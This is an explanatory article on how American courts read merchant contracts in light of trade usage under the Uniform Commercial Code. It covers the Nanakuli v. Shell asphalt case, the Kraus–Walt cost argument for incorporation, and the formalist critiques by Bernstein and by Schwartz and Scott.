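# Empirical challenges to courts' reliance on merchant custom

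## What trade usage is and how American courts use it

Trade usage is a practice that firms in a place or line of business follow so regularly that anyone dealing there may expect it in a given transaction. American courts interpret business contracts in light of such practices, even when the parties never wrote them down. They do so under the Uniform Commercial Code (the Code), a model statute that the states have adopted with variations and whose Article 2 governs sales of goods. Lawyers call the policy "incorporation" because it makes trade usage part of the parties' agreement. The policy depends on beliefs about merchants' behavior that scholars had hardly tested until the 1990s. Lisa Bernstein, a law professor now at the University of Chicago, then began publishing studies of trade associations and their private tribunals.

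A standard illustration is *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Nanakuli, the second-largest asphalt paving contractor in Hawaii, bought its asphalt from Shell under a long-term contract signed in 1969. The price clause read "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery." In January 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, Shell raised its price from $44 to $76 a ton. Nanakuli had already committed to jobs that needed 7,200 tons, at bids based on the old price, and it asked Shell to keep that price for those jobs. Shell refused. The contract's wording alone favored Shell, because it applied the 1974 posted price to asphalt delivered in 1974.

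Nanakuli replied that every supplier to the paving trade on the island of Oahu gave "price protection", meaning that when prices rose, the supplier kept charging the old price for work the paver had already bid on. Government agencies awarded the largest paving contracts, and none of them accepted escalation clauses, which allow a contractor to pass on a rise in the cost of materials. A paver who bid at one price and bought at a higher one therefore took the loss. Managers from two firms that sold aggregate, the crushed rock that pavers mix with asphalt, testified that their companies had protected pavers for years and took the paver's word for the tonnage. Chevron, the only other asphalt supplier in Hawaii, had protected its own main customer on 12,000 tons in March 1969, under a written contract that did not mention the practice. Shell itself had held the old price for Nanakuli for four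 months in 1970 and three months in 1971.

The jury awarded Nanakuli $220,800, but the trial judge set the verdict aside. His main reason was a 1970 letter in which Shell had asked its customers to sign a firm contract for each job within 15 days of winning it. He believed Nanakuli should have done so if it wanted price protection. He also found the price clause unambiguous. The Ninth Circuit reinstated the verdict, noting that a contract signed after the award would have done little for a paver whose supplier raised the price between bid and award. Under its ruling, the clause in effect meant Shell's price when Nanakuli bid for the job. Shell had objected that it sold asphalt, not rock, so the practices of rock sellers were irrelevant. The judges answered that Shell should have known how paving suppliers behaved because the market was so small and Nanakuli was almost its only customer on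 the island. They also found it significant that the Shell managers who turned Nanakuli down were new to the business, had not seen the contracts before meeting Nanakuli's representative, and searched the files for written proof of past price protection without asking Shell's own representative in Hawaii.

The court's second ground was that Shell had not set its price in good faith. Chevron had announced its 1974 increase at least six weeks ahead, whereas Shell's letter arrived on January 4, when the new price was already in force. Judge Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, agreed with the result but warned that juries should not derive a specific term such as price protection from a general idea of good faith. He said they needed a well-established custom or some other objective standard of which both sides had clear notice. This second ground has held up less well than the first.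 In December 2024 the same court, applying California law in *Windy Cove, Inc. v. Circle K Stores Inc*, counted *Nanakuli* among a minority of decisions on good faith in pricing. That case did not address trade usage as a source of contract terms.

### The definition and the rule of proof

The Code defines a usage of trade as any "practice or method of dealing" that people in a place, vocation or trade observe so regularly "as to justify an expectation that it will be observed" in the transaction in question. A usage may give particular meaning to specific terms of the agreement, and it may "supplement or qualify" them. The provision is now section 1-303, and the North Carolina General Assembly's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade* is a typical enactment. Older cases, including *Nanakuli*, cite it as section 1-205, but its wording has barely changed.

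This standard is looser than the old English tests it replaced, which required a custom to be ancient and universal. The drafters dropped both requirements in the Official Comments, the explanatory notes that accompany the Code, and asked only that "the great majority of decent dealers" currently follow the practice. A usage can also count against a party that did not know of it, as long as the party works in the trade or should have been aware of the practice. This is how the practices of rock sellers came to count against an oil company.

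The existence and scope of a usage "must be proved as facts", so a party relying on one must present evidence of it, after giving the other side fair notice. The jury, or the judge in a trial without one, decides whether the practice exists and how far it reaches. But once a party has established that a written trade code embodies the usage, interpreting the code is a question of law for the judge. The statute does not specify what kind of evidence is sufficient, and Bernstein (2015) found in *Custom in the Courts* that it often consists only of testimony from the parties and their employees.

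The evidence can also leave the details of a usage unclear. Shell argued that nobody could tell whether price protection meant keeping the old price for a few months or for a fixed tonnage, since suppliers had done both. The Ninth Circuit left that question to the jury, relying on a drafters' comment about trades that follow a general pattern but haven't settled the details. Under that comment, a party in such a trade can claim at least "the minimum variation demonstrated".

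### Interpreting a term and filling a gap

Courts use trade usage to interpret a contract's words and to fill gaps where the contract is silent. The Ninth Circuit discussed a Georgia case about interpretation, in which children's clothing was to be delivered in "June-Aug." The seller made its first shipments around August 15 and believed it had until August 31 to send the rest. The buyer offered to prove that in the teenage clothing trade the phrase meant a large shipment in June, a similar one in July and only about a fifth of the goods in August. The appeals court let the claim go forward. In a gap-filling case, an Indiana court considered a beer distributorship agreement that did not limit how many distributors the brewer could appoint, and it admitted evidence that the industry's custom was one distributor to an area.

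Using trade usage to fill gaps in a contract is more ambitious than using it to interpret the contract's terms. J. H. Levie, a commentator whom the judges in *Nanakuli* quoted, wrote in 1965 that a court that uses custom to settle a point the contract doesn't address "is really making a contract for the parties". He saw nothing wrong with that, but thought it might explain why courts so often asked for clear and convincing proof. Bernstein points out that under the Code's theory there is no gap to fill, because usage is part of the agreement from the start. She still keeps the distinction when she sorts the reported cases, and counts a case as gap-filling if the written contract did not address the issue. Interpretation accounts for 38.5% of the usage disputes she classified, and gap-filling for 9.9%.

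*Nanakuli* shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. One can say that usage changed the meaning of the contract's price clause, or that the clause left open what would happen to jobs already bid when the price rose. The choice matters because courts have less room to apply custom when a clause already covers the point.

An express term, one the parties stated in words, nominally prevails over a trade usage when the two cannot reasonably be read as consistent. But many courts treat them as consistent, and so apply the usage, unless it "totally negates" the term.

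Very little fails that test. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a custom letting the buyer set the price would have totally negated Shell's clause, whereas holding the old price for committed work was only an exception to it. Some courts have been stricter, and the results can be hard to reconcile. In 1971 the federal appeals court in *Columbia Nitrogen v. Royster* held that a buyer could try to prove that, by trade custom, a stated minimum tonnage of phosphate was only an estimate. Four years later a federal court in Georgia refused to hear much the same argument about a concrete contract because, it said, the argument would let one side abandon the stated quantity. The judges in *Nanakuli* thought the factual differences between the two cases "very minor".

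Parties can keep a usage out of their contract by excluding it specifically. A detailed clause on the same subject is not enough, according to Bernstein, and it is unclear whether courts will honour a general clause that rules out all trade usage. One form book therefore advises lawyers to name each unwanted usage, describe its normal effect and state what replaces it.

### Llewellyn's plan for merchant experts

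The Code's principal drafter was Karl Llewellyn, a Columbia professor and leading legal realist. The realists distrusted deducing results from abstract legal principles and wanted law to take account of how people actually behave. Llewellyn was fond of a passage in which Levin Goldschmidt, a nineteenth-century German commercial lawyer, wrote that every situation in ordinary life contains its own fitting rules and that the lawmaker's highest task is to uncover this "immanent law". Whitman's *Commercial Law and the American Volk* traces much of the Code's design to that tradition, including its frequent use of "reasonable" conduct and trade custom, instead of fixed rules, as standards for judges to apply.

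Scholars dispute how far Llewellyn meant to defer to business. Snyder (2007), in *Clouds of Mystery*, quotes him as telling a conference in 1940 that he believed in conforming to market practices where they were sound and controlling them where they needed control: "The law is not to abdicate to business." Snyder concludes that Article 2 was a New Deal scheme for regulating hard bargaining, presented as legal realism. If he is right, evidence about what merchants do and want weakens the Code's original purpose less than it weakens the usual modern defence that courts are carrying out the parties' own bargain.

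On either reading, Llewellyn did not expect ordinary jurors to know the customs of the textile trade. His 1941 draft provided for "Merchant Experts on Mercantile Facts", who would decide questions such as whether goods conformed to the contract, whether a defect was substantial and whether a merchant had acted reasonably. His reasons, as Bernstein recounts them, were practical. Preparing a dispute over textile quality for trial could take three weeks, and the witness a seller chose tended to be the seller's "man".

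The proposal for merchant juries was dropped. Kamp (1998), in *Uptown Act*, describes how Llewellyn's group gave up its more radical ideas to get a code that state legislatures would pass. He regards the present ranking of express terms and usage as a similar compromise, between people who wanted commercial law to follow trade norms and people who wanted it to follow individual contracts. Pennsylvania adopted the Code in 1953, and by 1966 forty-eight jurisdictions had enacted it. The Code kept its references to usage and commercial reasonableness, but ordinary judges and juries had to decide what they meant. Kamp blames much of the Code's vagueness on this, since Llewellyn had written those standards for merchants to apply. Snyder, however, suspects that juries drawn from a trade would have enforced cartel rules and punished competitors for "unfair" prices.

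### Trade associations and their tribunals

Some trades run their own panels, similar to Llewellyn's. Many trade associations, which are organisations of firms in one line of business, publish trade rules. These are written rules for their members' contracts, such as the Worth Street rules of the New York textile merchants. Associations in the grain and feed, cotton and diamond trades also run merchant tribunals, which are arbitration panels of people from the trade who decide disputes privately in place of a court. The tribunals hear disputes between members, and can hear disputes involving outsiders whose contracts contain an arbitration clause. Llewellyn's experts would have answered questions of fact within a public lawsuit, whereas a merchant tribunal decides the whole case. Tribunal decisions are therefore some of the best available evidence of how merchants judge other merchants when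 they choose the method themselves.

### Three assumptions

Incorporation in court requires more than some shared habits among merchants. In *The Myth Of Trade Usages*, Bernstein (2018) identifies three assumptions behind the Code and similar laws abroad, but acknowledges that her evidence may not be extensive enough to disprove them outright.

Courts that rely on trade usage assume that unwritten usages exist. In the Oahu paving case against Shell, the proof was about as good as a litigant could hope for. The market had only a handful of suppliers and two large pavers, and Shell gave no example of a supplier who had refused price protection before 1974. A trade that spans a continent may offer no comparable proof.

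Another is that a court can establish the existence and content of a usage with reasonable accuracy, and at a cost that the parties would have thought reasonable when they made the contract. Even when a practice exists, proving it can cost more than it is worth, or the court can misunderstand it.

The last assumption is that merchants want courts to consult usage at all. Shell clearly did not in 1974, but it was facing a claim for $220,800, so its position is weak evidence of what merchants generally want. The relevant question is which method of interpretation buyers and sellers would choose when they sign a contract, before either knows which side of a dispute it will be on.

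## The case for reading contracts in the light of trade usage

Buyers and sellers signing a contract have reason to prefer the method of interpretation that costs them least overall. Kraus and Walt built the most thorough defence of trade usage on that idea in their 1999 paper, *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy*. They complained that critics of the Code had counted only one of the costs.

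Those critics had focused on the mistakes judges and juries make when identifying a custom. Kraus and Walt accept that contextual reading, which draws on evidence of commercial practice even where the words seem clear, probably produces more mistakes than formalist reading, which keeps to the written words and their ordinary meaning. But contextual reading lets merchants write shorter contracts in language they already use. If that saves them more than the extra mistakes cost, contextual reading is the better policy.

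### Why predictability is not enough

The argument starts from a rule that American law students learn in their first weeks, that courts ignore private meanings. A party who can prove that he privately used the word "dog" to mean cat will still get a dog. Once people know the rule, they choose words that a court will read the way they want. Parties can therefore get the contract they intend under almost any predictable rule of interpretation, but the rules differ in how much it costs them to do so.

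Kraus and Walt illustrate this with an imaginary legal system in which courts enforce a contract only if its main terms come from an official list. Everyone could be fairly sure how a court would rule. But merchants would have to learn the list, and those who wanted a term not on it would have to accept a worse one or do without an enforceable contract.

Specification cost is what parties spend to state their terms, plus what they lose by settling for terms that are cheaper to state. Interpretive error cost is what they lose because a court misreads the contract or because they guard against that risk. A seller who fears a misreading may invest less in preparing for a deal, or pay for protection against a bad ruling, even if no dispute arises. Other things being equal, the best method of interpretation minimizes the sum of the two costs.

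On this test, proof that courts often get customs wrong doesn't settle whether they should consult custom, because the answer also depends on what merchants would spend on drafting if courts stopped. The defenders acknowledge that the risk of error doesn't favour their side. A judge who applies ordinary meaning can go wrong only by misunderstanding it, whereas a judge who applies trade meaning can also pick the wrong trade or locality.

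### What trade language saves

Much of the saving comes from terms of art, the words and phrases that people in a field use as shorthand. Goetz and Scott (1985), in *The Limits of Expanded Choice*, cite a 1971 Michigan case in which, by trade usage, "commercial quality" steel had to have a carbon content between 1010 and 1020, two numbers from the industry's grading scale. The phrase conveyed a technical specification to anyone who knew the trade, without further explanation. Under a formalist rule, the parties would have had to translate it into ordinary English, or accept a vaguer term because the translation wasn't worth the trouble.

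Some shared understandings are even harder to write down. Competent speakers of English cannot list every correct use of an ordinary word, though they recognise one when they hear it. Kraus and Walt think that many trade terms work the same way, with implications that merchants could not think of in advance but would agree on once a particular problem arose. Price protection on Oahu is a plausible example. A full clause would have had to specify which bids counted, what happened if a job was delayed, and the duration and tonnage covered. The Ninth Circuit left duration and tonnage to the jury, which makes mistakes more likely.

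Formalist courts also make mistakes, because merchants do not always notice that they are using trade language. A steel buyer who writes "commercial quality" may think it is plain English, and a judge with only a dictionary could reasonably conclude that any saleable steel would do. The judge would then enforce a bargain that neither side had made, despite applying the formalist rule correctly. Kraus and Walt concede that experience would make such mistakes rarer, but they doubt that it would eliminate them. In a complex deal, finding every word that both sides take for granted could be very expensive, and perhaps impossible.

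The argument that trade usage saves parties from having to define their terms is strongest for firms that write their own contracts quickly and without lawyers. A company that uses a standard form for thousands of sales can spread the cost of a careful definition over all of them, so it gains much less from a court's willingness to supply one.

### The two costs in an invented example

In a hypothetical example, firms in a trade sign 1,000 contracts and lose $20,000 each time a court misreads one. Under formalist reading, they spend $200 drafting each contract, and courts err in 10% of disputes. Under contextual reading, they spend $50 per contract, and courts err in 25%.

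| | Formalist reading | Contextual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting 1,000 contracts | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Errors if 2% of contracts lead to disputes | 2 errors, $40,000 | 5 errors, $100,000 |
| **Total at 2%** | **$240,000** | **$150,000** |
| Errors if 5% of contracts lead to disputes | 5 errors, $100,000 | 12.5 errors on average, $250,000 |
| **Total at 5%** | **$300,000** | **$300,000** |

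When 2% of contracts end in a dispute, courts using contextual reading make two and a half times as many errors, yet the trade as a whole is $90,000 better off. This is because every contract has to be drafted, but only a few reach a court.

More generally, contextual reading is cheaper when the drafting cost it saves per contract exceeds the dispute rate times the difference in error rates times the loss per error. Here it saves $150 a contract. The error rates differ by 15 percentage points, which at $20,000 an error comes to $3,000 a dispute, so the two methods cost the same when 5% of contracts are disputed. If 10% were disputed, formalist reading would be $150,000 cheaper.

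The answer depends on numbers that nobody can state with confidence. If an error cost $50,000 instead of $20,000, the break-even point would fall from 5% of contracts to 2%. The comparison also leaves out the expense of the trial. Gillette (2004), in *The Law Merchant in the Modern Age*, includes these administrative costs as a third item, because a court that relies on usage has to discover it, define its scope and decide whether it applies. In the example with 20 disputes, an extra $4,500 of legal expense per dispute would eliminate the advantage of contextual reading. Kraus and Walt acknowledge that such costs could reverse the result, but they assume for the sake of argument that the two methods cost the same to administer. That assumption favors their side in American courts, where extensive pretrial discovery and lay juries make evidence of context especially expensive, as Katz (2004)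 observes in *The Relative Costs of Incorporating Trade Usage into Domestic versus International Sales*.

Lawmakers could, however, reduce the error rate. Kraus and Walt suggest giving questions of usage to specialist judges or to merchant juries like those Llewellyn wanted. Lawmakers could also demand a higher standard of proof, or admit only written trade codes and corroborated expert testimony. If such changes cut the contextual error rate in the example from 25% to 15%, the total at a 5% dispute rate would fall from $300,000 to $200,000.

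Some of these remedies, however, would undercut the case for incorporation. A court that looked only at written codes would miss the understandings that merchants find hardest to write down, which are a large part of the reason for consulting usage. The defence of incorporation is also partly a defence of a hypothetical statute. Kraus and Walt conclude that "a carefully designed incorporation regime" would be better than plain meaning, which is compatible with thinking that American courts currently apply the Code badly.

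Kraus and Walt's case also depends on the range of businesses the Code has to cover. If every firm wanted the same terms, a legislature could define them all in advance and tell judges to apply the definitions strictly, with low drafting costs and few errors. But Article 2 governs nearly every sale of goods in the country, so defining every term in advance isn't feasible. Kraus and Walt therefore regard the grain trade's private tribunal as an exception that the Code allows for. They respond to Bernstein's other findings that local customs are enough for the Code's purposes and that merchants consider most of their regular practices binding.

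### Usage as the term most parties would choose

Merchants also save by leaving terms out of their contracts. When a contract doesn't address an issue, a court has to supply a default, a term that applies unless the parties agree otherwise. A sensible default is the term most parties in that position would have chosen, because then only the minority who want something different have to negotiate it and write it down.

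Gillette explains that a trade usage may be good evidence of that choice because earlier merchants may have negotiated an issue repeatedly, reached the same answer each time and eventually stopped discussing it. A court that adopts their answer spares later merchants the expense of negotiating without changing who bears which risk. Goetz and Scott give the example of a seller of purebred animals, who by custom must supply pedigree papers even if the contract does not mention them.

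But customs arise in other ways, and Gillette does not think that courts should enforce all of them. A cartel may impose a practice that suits its members, and the firms it harms may go along because they would do even worse by deviating alone. Such a custom can be regular even if a competitive market would not have produced it. He is more favourable to conventions that simply get everyone doing the same thing, such as a rule on whether an acceptance takes effect when it is sent or when it is received, where either version works as long as everyone follows it. Firms may also adopt a rule because a respected body, such as a trade association, has publicised it, though influential members can tilt the rule in their own favour.

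The hardest cases are practices that merchants adopt to show they are good partners. A buyer who receives defective goods may let the seller try again without intending to give up the right to refuse. Gillette says that courts should not enforce such a practice when the parties meant it only as a favour, but he adds that parties sometimes want it to be binding and that outsiders struggle to tell the difference. Regular use of a practice is therefore not enough to show that most merchants would choose it as a legal term.

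Gillette expects useful customs to develop where firms have similar interests, deal with each other repeatedly and can see whether others comply. Newcomers also need some way to learn the customs. The Oahu paving market met most of these conditions. Like Bernstein, he adds that a court must be able to verify the custom accurately and at reasonable cost.

Gillette studied trade usage in international sales, where it seems harder to rely on because the parties are scattered and come from different legal cultures. He examined decisions under the United Nations convention on international sales, which also makes trade usage part of the contract, and found that courts and arbitrators had mostly considered usages that an outsider could check. He concluded that they had avoided the serious problems that critics predicted, though perhaps by giving usage a fairly small role.

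This success may not carry over to American domestic law. Katz agrees that usage has worked well under the convention, but he finds little in Gillette's account to explain why tribunals would stay so restrained. He puts more weight on the cheaper procedure and on the parties' freedom to choose another country's law, pick a different tribunal or exclude the convention's rule on usage. American firms litigating under the Code have much less freedom of this kind.

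### The objection that courts freeze customs

Goetz and Scott share much of the defenders' enthusiasm for customary terms. A term that many firms have used over many years has been tested in a way that no single drafter could match. A term's defects show up only when something unusual happens, and a firm that invents a better clause cannot stop its competitors from copying it. For most parties, they write, customary terms are both better and cheaper than terms they draft themselves.

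One worry is that once a judge holds that a trade practice controls the meaning of a contract, the practice becomes an implied term in every transaction of that type. Firms that want something else then have to contract out of it, and the court must decide whether their wording replaces the custom or only adds to it. In 1973, a Texas court allowed evidence of usage to show that "capacities shall not be less than indicated" permitted reasonable variations in cooling capacity, even though it is hard to think of an ordinary phrase that expresses a firm minimum more clearly.

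Judges can also make the opposite mistake. In a 1975 Pennsylvania case, a contract let the seller pass on cost increases up to a ceiling. When its costs rose far beyond anything foreseen, the seller asked to be excused under a protection that the law normally implies. The court refused, reasoning that the parties must have meant the ceiling to put that risk on the seller. Goetz and Scott treat this as an example of a clause that supplements the standard terms and ends up displacing one of them.

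In the longer term, contract terms may stop improving. Firms keep wording that courts have already approved, even if it suits their business badly, so they try fewer of the experiments that might lead to new customs. Goetz and Scott quote a 1983 letter to a computer magazine from the president of a software company. He explained that his firm had copied the licence of a larger one, Digital Research, which had used it successfully against pirates, although most software firms were willing to be less restrictive in practice. Because this example concerns written clauses, it is better evidence that firms keep tested language than that customs stop developing.

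Scott's *Rethinking The Uniformity Norm In Commercial Law* describes a conflict between two jobs that courts perform. A court can best interpret the terms that particular parties chose by excluding evidence of context, but it needs that evidence to develop default terms that suit the trade at large, because good defaults come from commercial practice.

Kraus and Walt call the freezing of customs "encrustation", a term Goetz and Scott had used more narrowly for the build-up of legal jargon in standard clauses. They concede that the problem could be serious. If a trade changes its practice while courts stick to their original finding, judges will misread later contracts, and merchants will have to pay to spell out their new practice.

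They reply that formalist reading does no better on this point. A formalist court doesn't consult current custom, so merchants must always write it into their contracts. A court that freezes a custom still preserves some of the saving in drafting costs, which a formalist court gives up entirely. They also doubt that formalist judges would respect unusual terms more. A judge inclined to favour custom would probably be just as inclined to favour dictionary meanings under a formalist system. If merchants wrote that their quantities were only estimates, such a judge might still hold them to the numbers. And if the problem is that courts rely on old decisions, a legislature could instruct them not to use case law to establish what a trade does now.

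The reply is convincing about drafting costs but less so about errors. Ordinary meanings change slowly and anyone can look them up, whereas an outdated custom preserved in a court decision may bind a firm that has never heard of it, and may be further from what the parties meant than the dictionary definition. Forbidding courts to rely on earlier cases would also have a drawback, since each litigant would have to prove the usage again. The Code's rule that usage "must be proved as facts" already favors fresh proof. The harm from relying on outdated decisions depends on how often customs change and how often courts fail to notice, and neither side offers figures.

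### The quantities nobody has measured

Kraus and Walt describe the whole dispute as a contest between "competing empirical hunches". The largest gap in the evidence is on specification costs. The defence rests on the difference between what firms spend on drafting when courts consult usage and what they would spend if courts did not, but nobody has measured it. Data on judicial errors under both methods are also missing. Kraus and Walt acknowledge that they are supposing, without proof, that merchants regard most of their regular practices as binding. That claim depends partly on how many sales are one-off deals, where favours between long-term partners matter less, and their only estimate is "many, perhaps a majority". On the other side of the dispute, Goetz and Scott call their own examples of stalled innovation anecdotal.

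Even perfect figures for drafting and error would not be enough to compare the methods of interpretation. Kraus and Walt hold constant the firms' decisions about whether to make a contract and on what terms, although the method of interpretation can affect both. If usage is likely to make a contract more expensive to perform than its words suggest, a firm may turn the deal down. Katz adds that firms spend money seeking advantage in negotiations and lawsuits, and that they need to control what their own employees and lawyers agree to. The choice of method also affects outsiders such as lenders, who may be able to read the contract but know nothing of the customs behind it. Katz would leave the choice to the parties, who know more about these costs than a court or legislature does.

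Without direct measurements, one can look at what merchants choose. Kraus and Walt argue that if courts misread usage as often as critics fear, most merchants would at least try to opt out of most of the Code's provisions. Yet they also accept that firms may stay with an inferior system because it is burdensome to learn a new one and persuade trading partners to switch. Katz points out that firms must also exclude unwanted usages one by one, which makes leaving harder. Most firms' staying with the Code is therefore weak evidence that they are content with it. When merchants do go to the expense of building a separate system, Kraus and Walt regard this as fairly strong evidence that the new system is better than the old one, but only for merchants of that kind.

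## The case for enforcing business contracts as written

Bernstein's main objection to contextual reading is that merchants follow some practices willingly only because nobody can force them to. A court that turns such a practice into a duty may impose a bargain the parties did not make, even if the custom is clear and the court describes it correctly.

Kraus and Walt imagine horse sellers who routinely exchange a lame horse or refund its price, even after the buyer has accepted it, but who would all deny any legal duty to do so. A seller may take the horse back because the buyer is likely to buy again next season. The seller may also be willing to do so only because the original sale remains enforceable, which lets the seller refuse a buyer who abuses the privilege.

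Bernstein, in *Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996), distinguishes relationship-preserving norms from end-game norms. Merchants follow relationship-preserving norms while they want to keep dealing with each other, but don't intend them to bind in court. End-game norms are the rules they want a third party to apply once the relationship has broken down. In the horse trade, the relationship-preserving norm is that the seller takes back a lame horse, and the end-game norm is that the sale is final once the buyer has accepted the horse. Courts mostly see merchants after the relationship has broken down, but much of the regular behaviour they are asked to consider comes from relationships that were going well.

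Cotton mills that Bernstein surveyed in 1997 similarly said they tried to settle disagreements among themselves and went to arbitration when all else failed. One mill reserved arbitration for extremely poor performance, non-delivery and failure to pay compensation.

### Why enforcing a concession makes it costly

If courts enforce contracts as written, a horse seller who takes back a lame horse loses only the price of that horse. If courts enforce customs, each refund also adds to the evidence later buyers can use to show that sellers owe refunds. A cautious seller will therefore refuse more often or insist on paperwork. The Code treats the parties' own past conduct in much the same way, so Bernstein expects firms to spend money controlling what their employees concede and to lose some useful adjustments. The Code's drafters wanted the law to reflect flexible commercial practice, but in her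 view enforcing that practice makes it less flexible.

Merchants could try to write the conditions for a concession into the contract, but many of those conditions are hard to prove. Two firms may know how far they trust each other and whether one will make up a shortfall next month, but a judge has no reliable way to find out. Bernstein argues that merchants therefore do best with enforceable promises about things a court can verify and informal understandings about things only they can observe. If a court also enforces the informal understandings, merchants can no longer keep the two separate.

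She gives the example of a contract for 100 bales of hay on the first of every month, at $50 a bale. The market price jumps in April, and on May 1 the seller delivers 85 bales. In court, the seller produces a study of 100 similar contracts. In a third the buyer accepted 80 bales, in a third 100 and in a third 120. A judge applying the Code would probably find a usage allowing deliveries to vary by 20 bales either way. But the buyers who accepted 80 bales may have received 120 the next month, from sellers they trusted, because delivering 100 on average is cheaper than delivering exactly 100 each time. A seller who keeps 15 bales back because the price has risen, and doesn't plan to make them up, is not following that practice.

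The Oahu paving case is open to the same doubt. Shell held its old price for Nanakuli in 1970 and 1971. It may have believed it had to, or it may have wanted to please almost its only customer on the island, and its conduct fits either explanation.

### Are most regular practices meant to bind?

Kraus and Walt agree that courts should not enforce favours, but reply that the Code does not require this, since a judge who recognised a practice as optional would have no reason to treat it as part of the contract. They see mistaking a favour for an obligation as just one more kind of judicial error, and expect it to be rare because they assume most regular practices are meant to bind. They reason that informal norms develop mainly in long relationships, whereas many sales are one-off deals. Where there is doubt, an expert witness could explain how the trade regards the practice.

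Bernstein answers with her study of reported trade usage cases from 1970 to 2007, in which at least 43.7% of the interpretation disputes were between parties who had done business before. One-off deals therefore don't represent the disputes that courts decide, although the figure doesn't measure how many of the alleged usages were really favours. Her other answer is more persuasive. Whether a practice looks regular depends on how the whole market trades, so in a market full of long-standing partners, a court may still apply the partners' habits to two strangers who deal once. The share of repeat dealers in court, including her own figure, is therefore a weak measure of the risk.

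She also doubts that courts could separate the two kinds of norm. The Code's test depends on what people expect, and regular partners do expect favours from each other. Finding out whether a whole trade regards a practice as legally binding would take an expensive survey that many merchants would be reluctant to answer. Kraus and Walt give the example of a seller who owes 10 bushels of wheat a month but has been delivering 8 without complaint from the buyer. The buyer may be waiving a right to 10, or both may understand the contract to allow 8 when supplies are short. They use the example to show that departing from the written words doesn't prove that a practice is a favour, but it doesn't prove an entitlement either. Neither side has counted how often each explanation is correct.

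### The fertiliser contract

Contextual reading may also not reduce drafting costs as promised. Bernstein imagines a contract that requires a seller to deliver 200 tons of fertiliser with a 22% nitrogen content on March 1 at a fixed price. The market price rises, and the seller delivers less fertiliser than agreed, late and below the stated grade. The seller has a possible defence on every point, even though nobody disputes these facts.

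| Contract term | What the seller delivered | Usage the seller could allege |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tons | 180 tons | Stated quantities are estimates, or a 20-ton difference is acceptable |
| 22% nitrogen | 16% nitrogen | A difference of up to eight percentage points is acceptable |
| Delivery on March 1 | Delivery on March 7 | Delivery dates are estimates |

The seller could add that the buyer broke the contract by leaving sales tax out of the payment. It could also ask for more time to fix the delivery, arguing that these usages gave it reason to expect the buyer to accept the goods at a reduced price. If the market had fallen instead, the buyer could have made similar claims, such as that 200 tons was only an upper limit or that the price was an estimate.

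Bernstein built the example from parts of several decided cases, including the *Columbia Nitrogen* dispute over minimum tonnages and a 1976 California case in which a court read a fixed quantity of potatoes as an estimate. The example shows what a party can argue but doesn't measure how often such arguments win. Even a weak claim can help the party making it, though, if it prevents summary judgment, which allows a court to rule without a trial when the parties have no real dispute about the facts. The buyer then has to pay for a trial or settle.

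When a court treats a firm quantity as an estimate, it can also give a party flexibility that firms normally pay for. Computer makers buy some components under fixed-quantity contracts and others under contracts that let the quantity vary. At Hewlett-Packard, the price difference was an estimated 15%. A buyer who chose the fixed contract and later persuaded a court that the quantity was only an estimate would get the flexibility at the lower, fixed-quantity price.

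To rule out these arguments, the parties to the fertiliser contract would have to exclude each possible usage separately. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 contracts with a 2% dispute rate, contextual reading cost $150,000 and formalist reading cost $240,000. If defensive drafting raised the cost of each contract from $50 to $150, contextual reading would cost $250,000 and formalist reading would be cheaper.

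That calculation assumes that the extra clauses prevent no errors. If they prevented one of the five expected misreadings, the contextual total would fall to $230,000 and contextual interpretation would again be cheaper. Bernstein argues that the two costs influence each other, since parties spend more on drafting when they are more afraid of being misread. Kraus and Walt's comparison needs to include that spending.

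Some firms would save little by relying on custom instead of writing out their terms, even if they trusted the courts to apply it. In a large company, the department that needs a part has usually written down its quality, quantity and delivery date before the purchasing department looks for a supplier, so copying those details into the contract takes almost no work. A firm that relied on custom would also have to check whether each new trading partner understood it the same way.

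### Claims about a private trade language

A party whose deal has turned out badly may argue that the contract's words had a special meaning. In a leading statement of the formalist position, Schwartz and Scott (2003) separate two questions conflated in such arguments, namely what the words mean in a given language and which language the parties were using. The parties may have used ordinary English, which Schwartz and Scott call "majority talk", or a private language shared by a trade or even by just the two parties.

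The meaning parties give a contract's words can differ greatly from the ordinary meaning. In a 1935 Minnesota case, a contract provided for a man's "wife" after his death. The word meant the woman he was living with, although he was still legally married to a wife he had deserted years earlier. A New York court let a party testify that an option described as unconditional had a condition. The buyer in *Columbia Nitrogen* made the same kind of claim about the language of a trade.

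Schwartz and Scott argue that the rule about language affects how easily parties can invent claims about which language their contract uses. If a contract really uses trade language, a party who wants to escape it can pretend that it is in ordinary English, but this helps only if the ordinary meaning happens to be clear, different and favourable. If the contract is in ordinary English, the same party can search many possible private languages for a meaning that helps. Courts that always listen to private-language claims therefore give disappointed parties many more chances to manipulate the contract. If a party had to declare a trade language at signing, before either side knew which meaning would be useful, the other side would have little reason to agree to one that did not exist.

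Bernstein agrees about the danger but doubts that declaring a trade language in advance would remove it. A firm that had agreed to contextual reading could still look for an employee willing to testify to a convenient meaning. Witnesses in the cases she studied sometimes described "my usage" or their own firm's usage as if it were the trade's. Even under a formalist default, parties might present a usage as an additional term instead of an interpretation. She concludes that the reform would also need strict rules excluding outside evidence of usage when the written contract is complete.

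She could not establish how common such manipulation is. Only six of the reported cases involved a trial over whether to apply a term's plain meaning or one based on usage, and it was hard to tell opportunism from an honest attempt to explain what the parties had meant. A party may also exaggerate a real practice, such as by claiming that a concession merchants make when prices are stable also applies when prices are volatile.

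### Why firms may accept less accurate courts

In *Contract Interpretation Redux*, Schwartz and Scott (2010) concede that more evidence is likely to make an interpretation more accurate, but they think that firms often have no reason to pay for it.

Under their proposal, the judge would normally consider the whole contract, an account of what the parties did to perform it, a dictionary and general knowledge of the world. The judge would exclude five other kinds of evidence: the parties' conduct under earlier contracts, their conduct under the present one as a guide to its meaning, what they said during negotiations, earlier documents and trade custom. If the narrower evidence makes courts err equally often and equally far in each direction, a firm's expected payoff equals its payoff under the correct reading, because the errors average zero.

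If the correct reading is worth $10,000 to a buyer, for example, a court that is equally likely to award $2,000 too much or too little still gives the buyer $10,000 on average. Better evidence might reduce the error to $500 either way, but the average would stay the same and the trial would cost more. A firm that cares only about average returns would choose the cheaper trial. Schwartz and Scott accept that a small company whose survival depends on one contract might prefer courts to hear more evidence.

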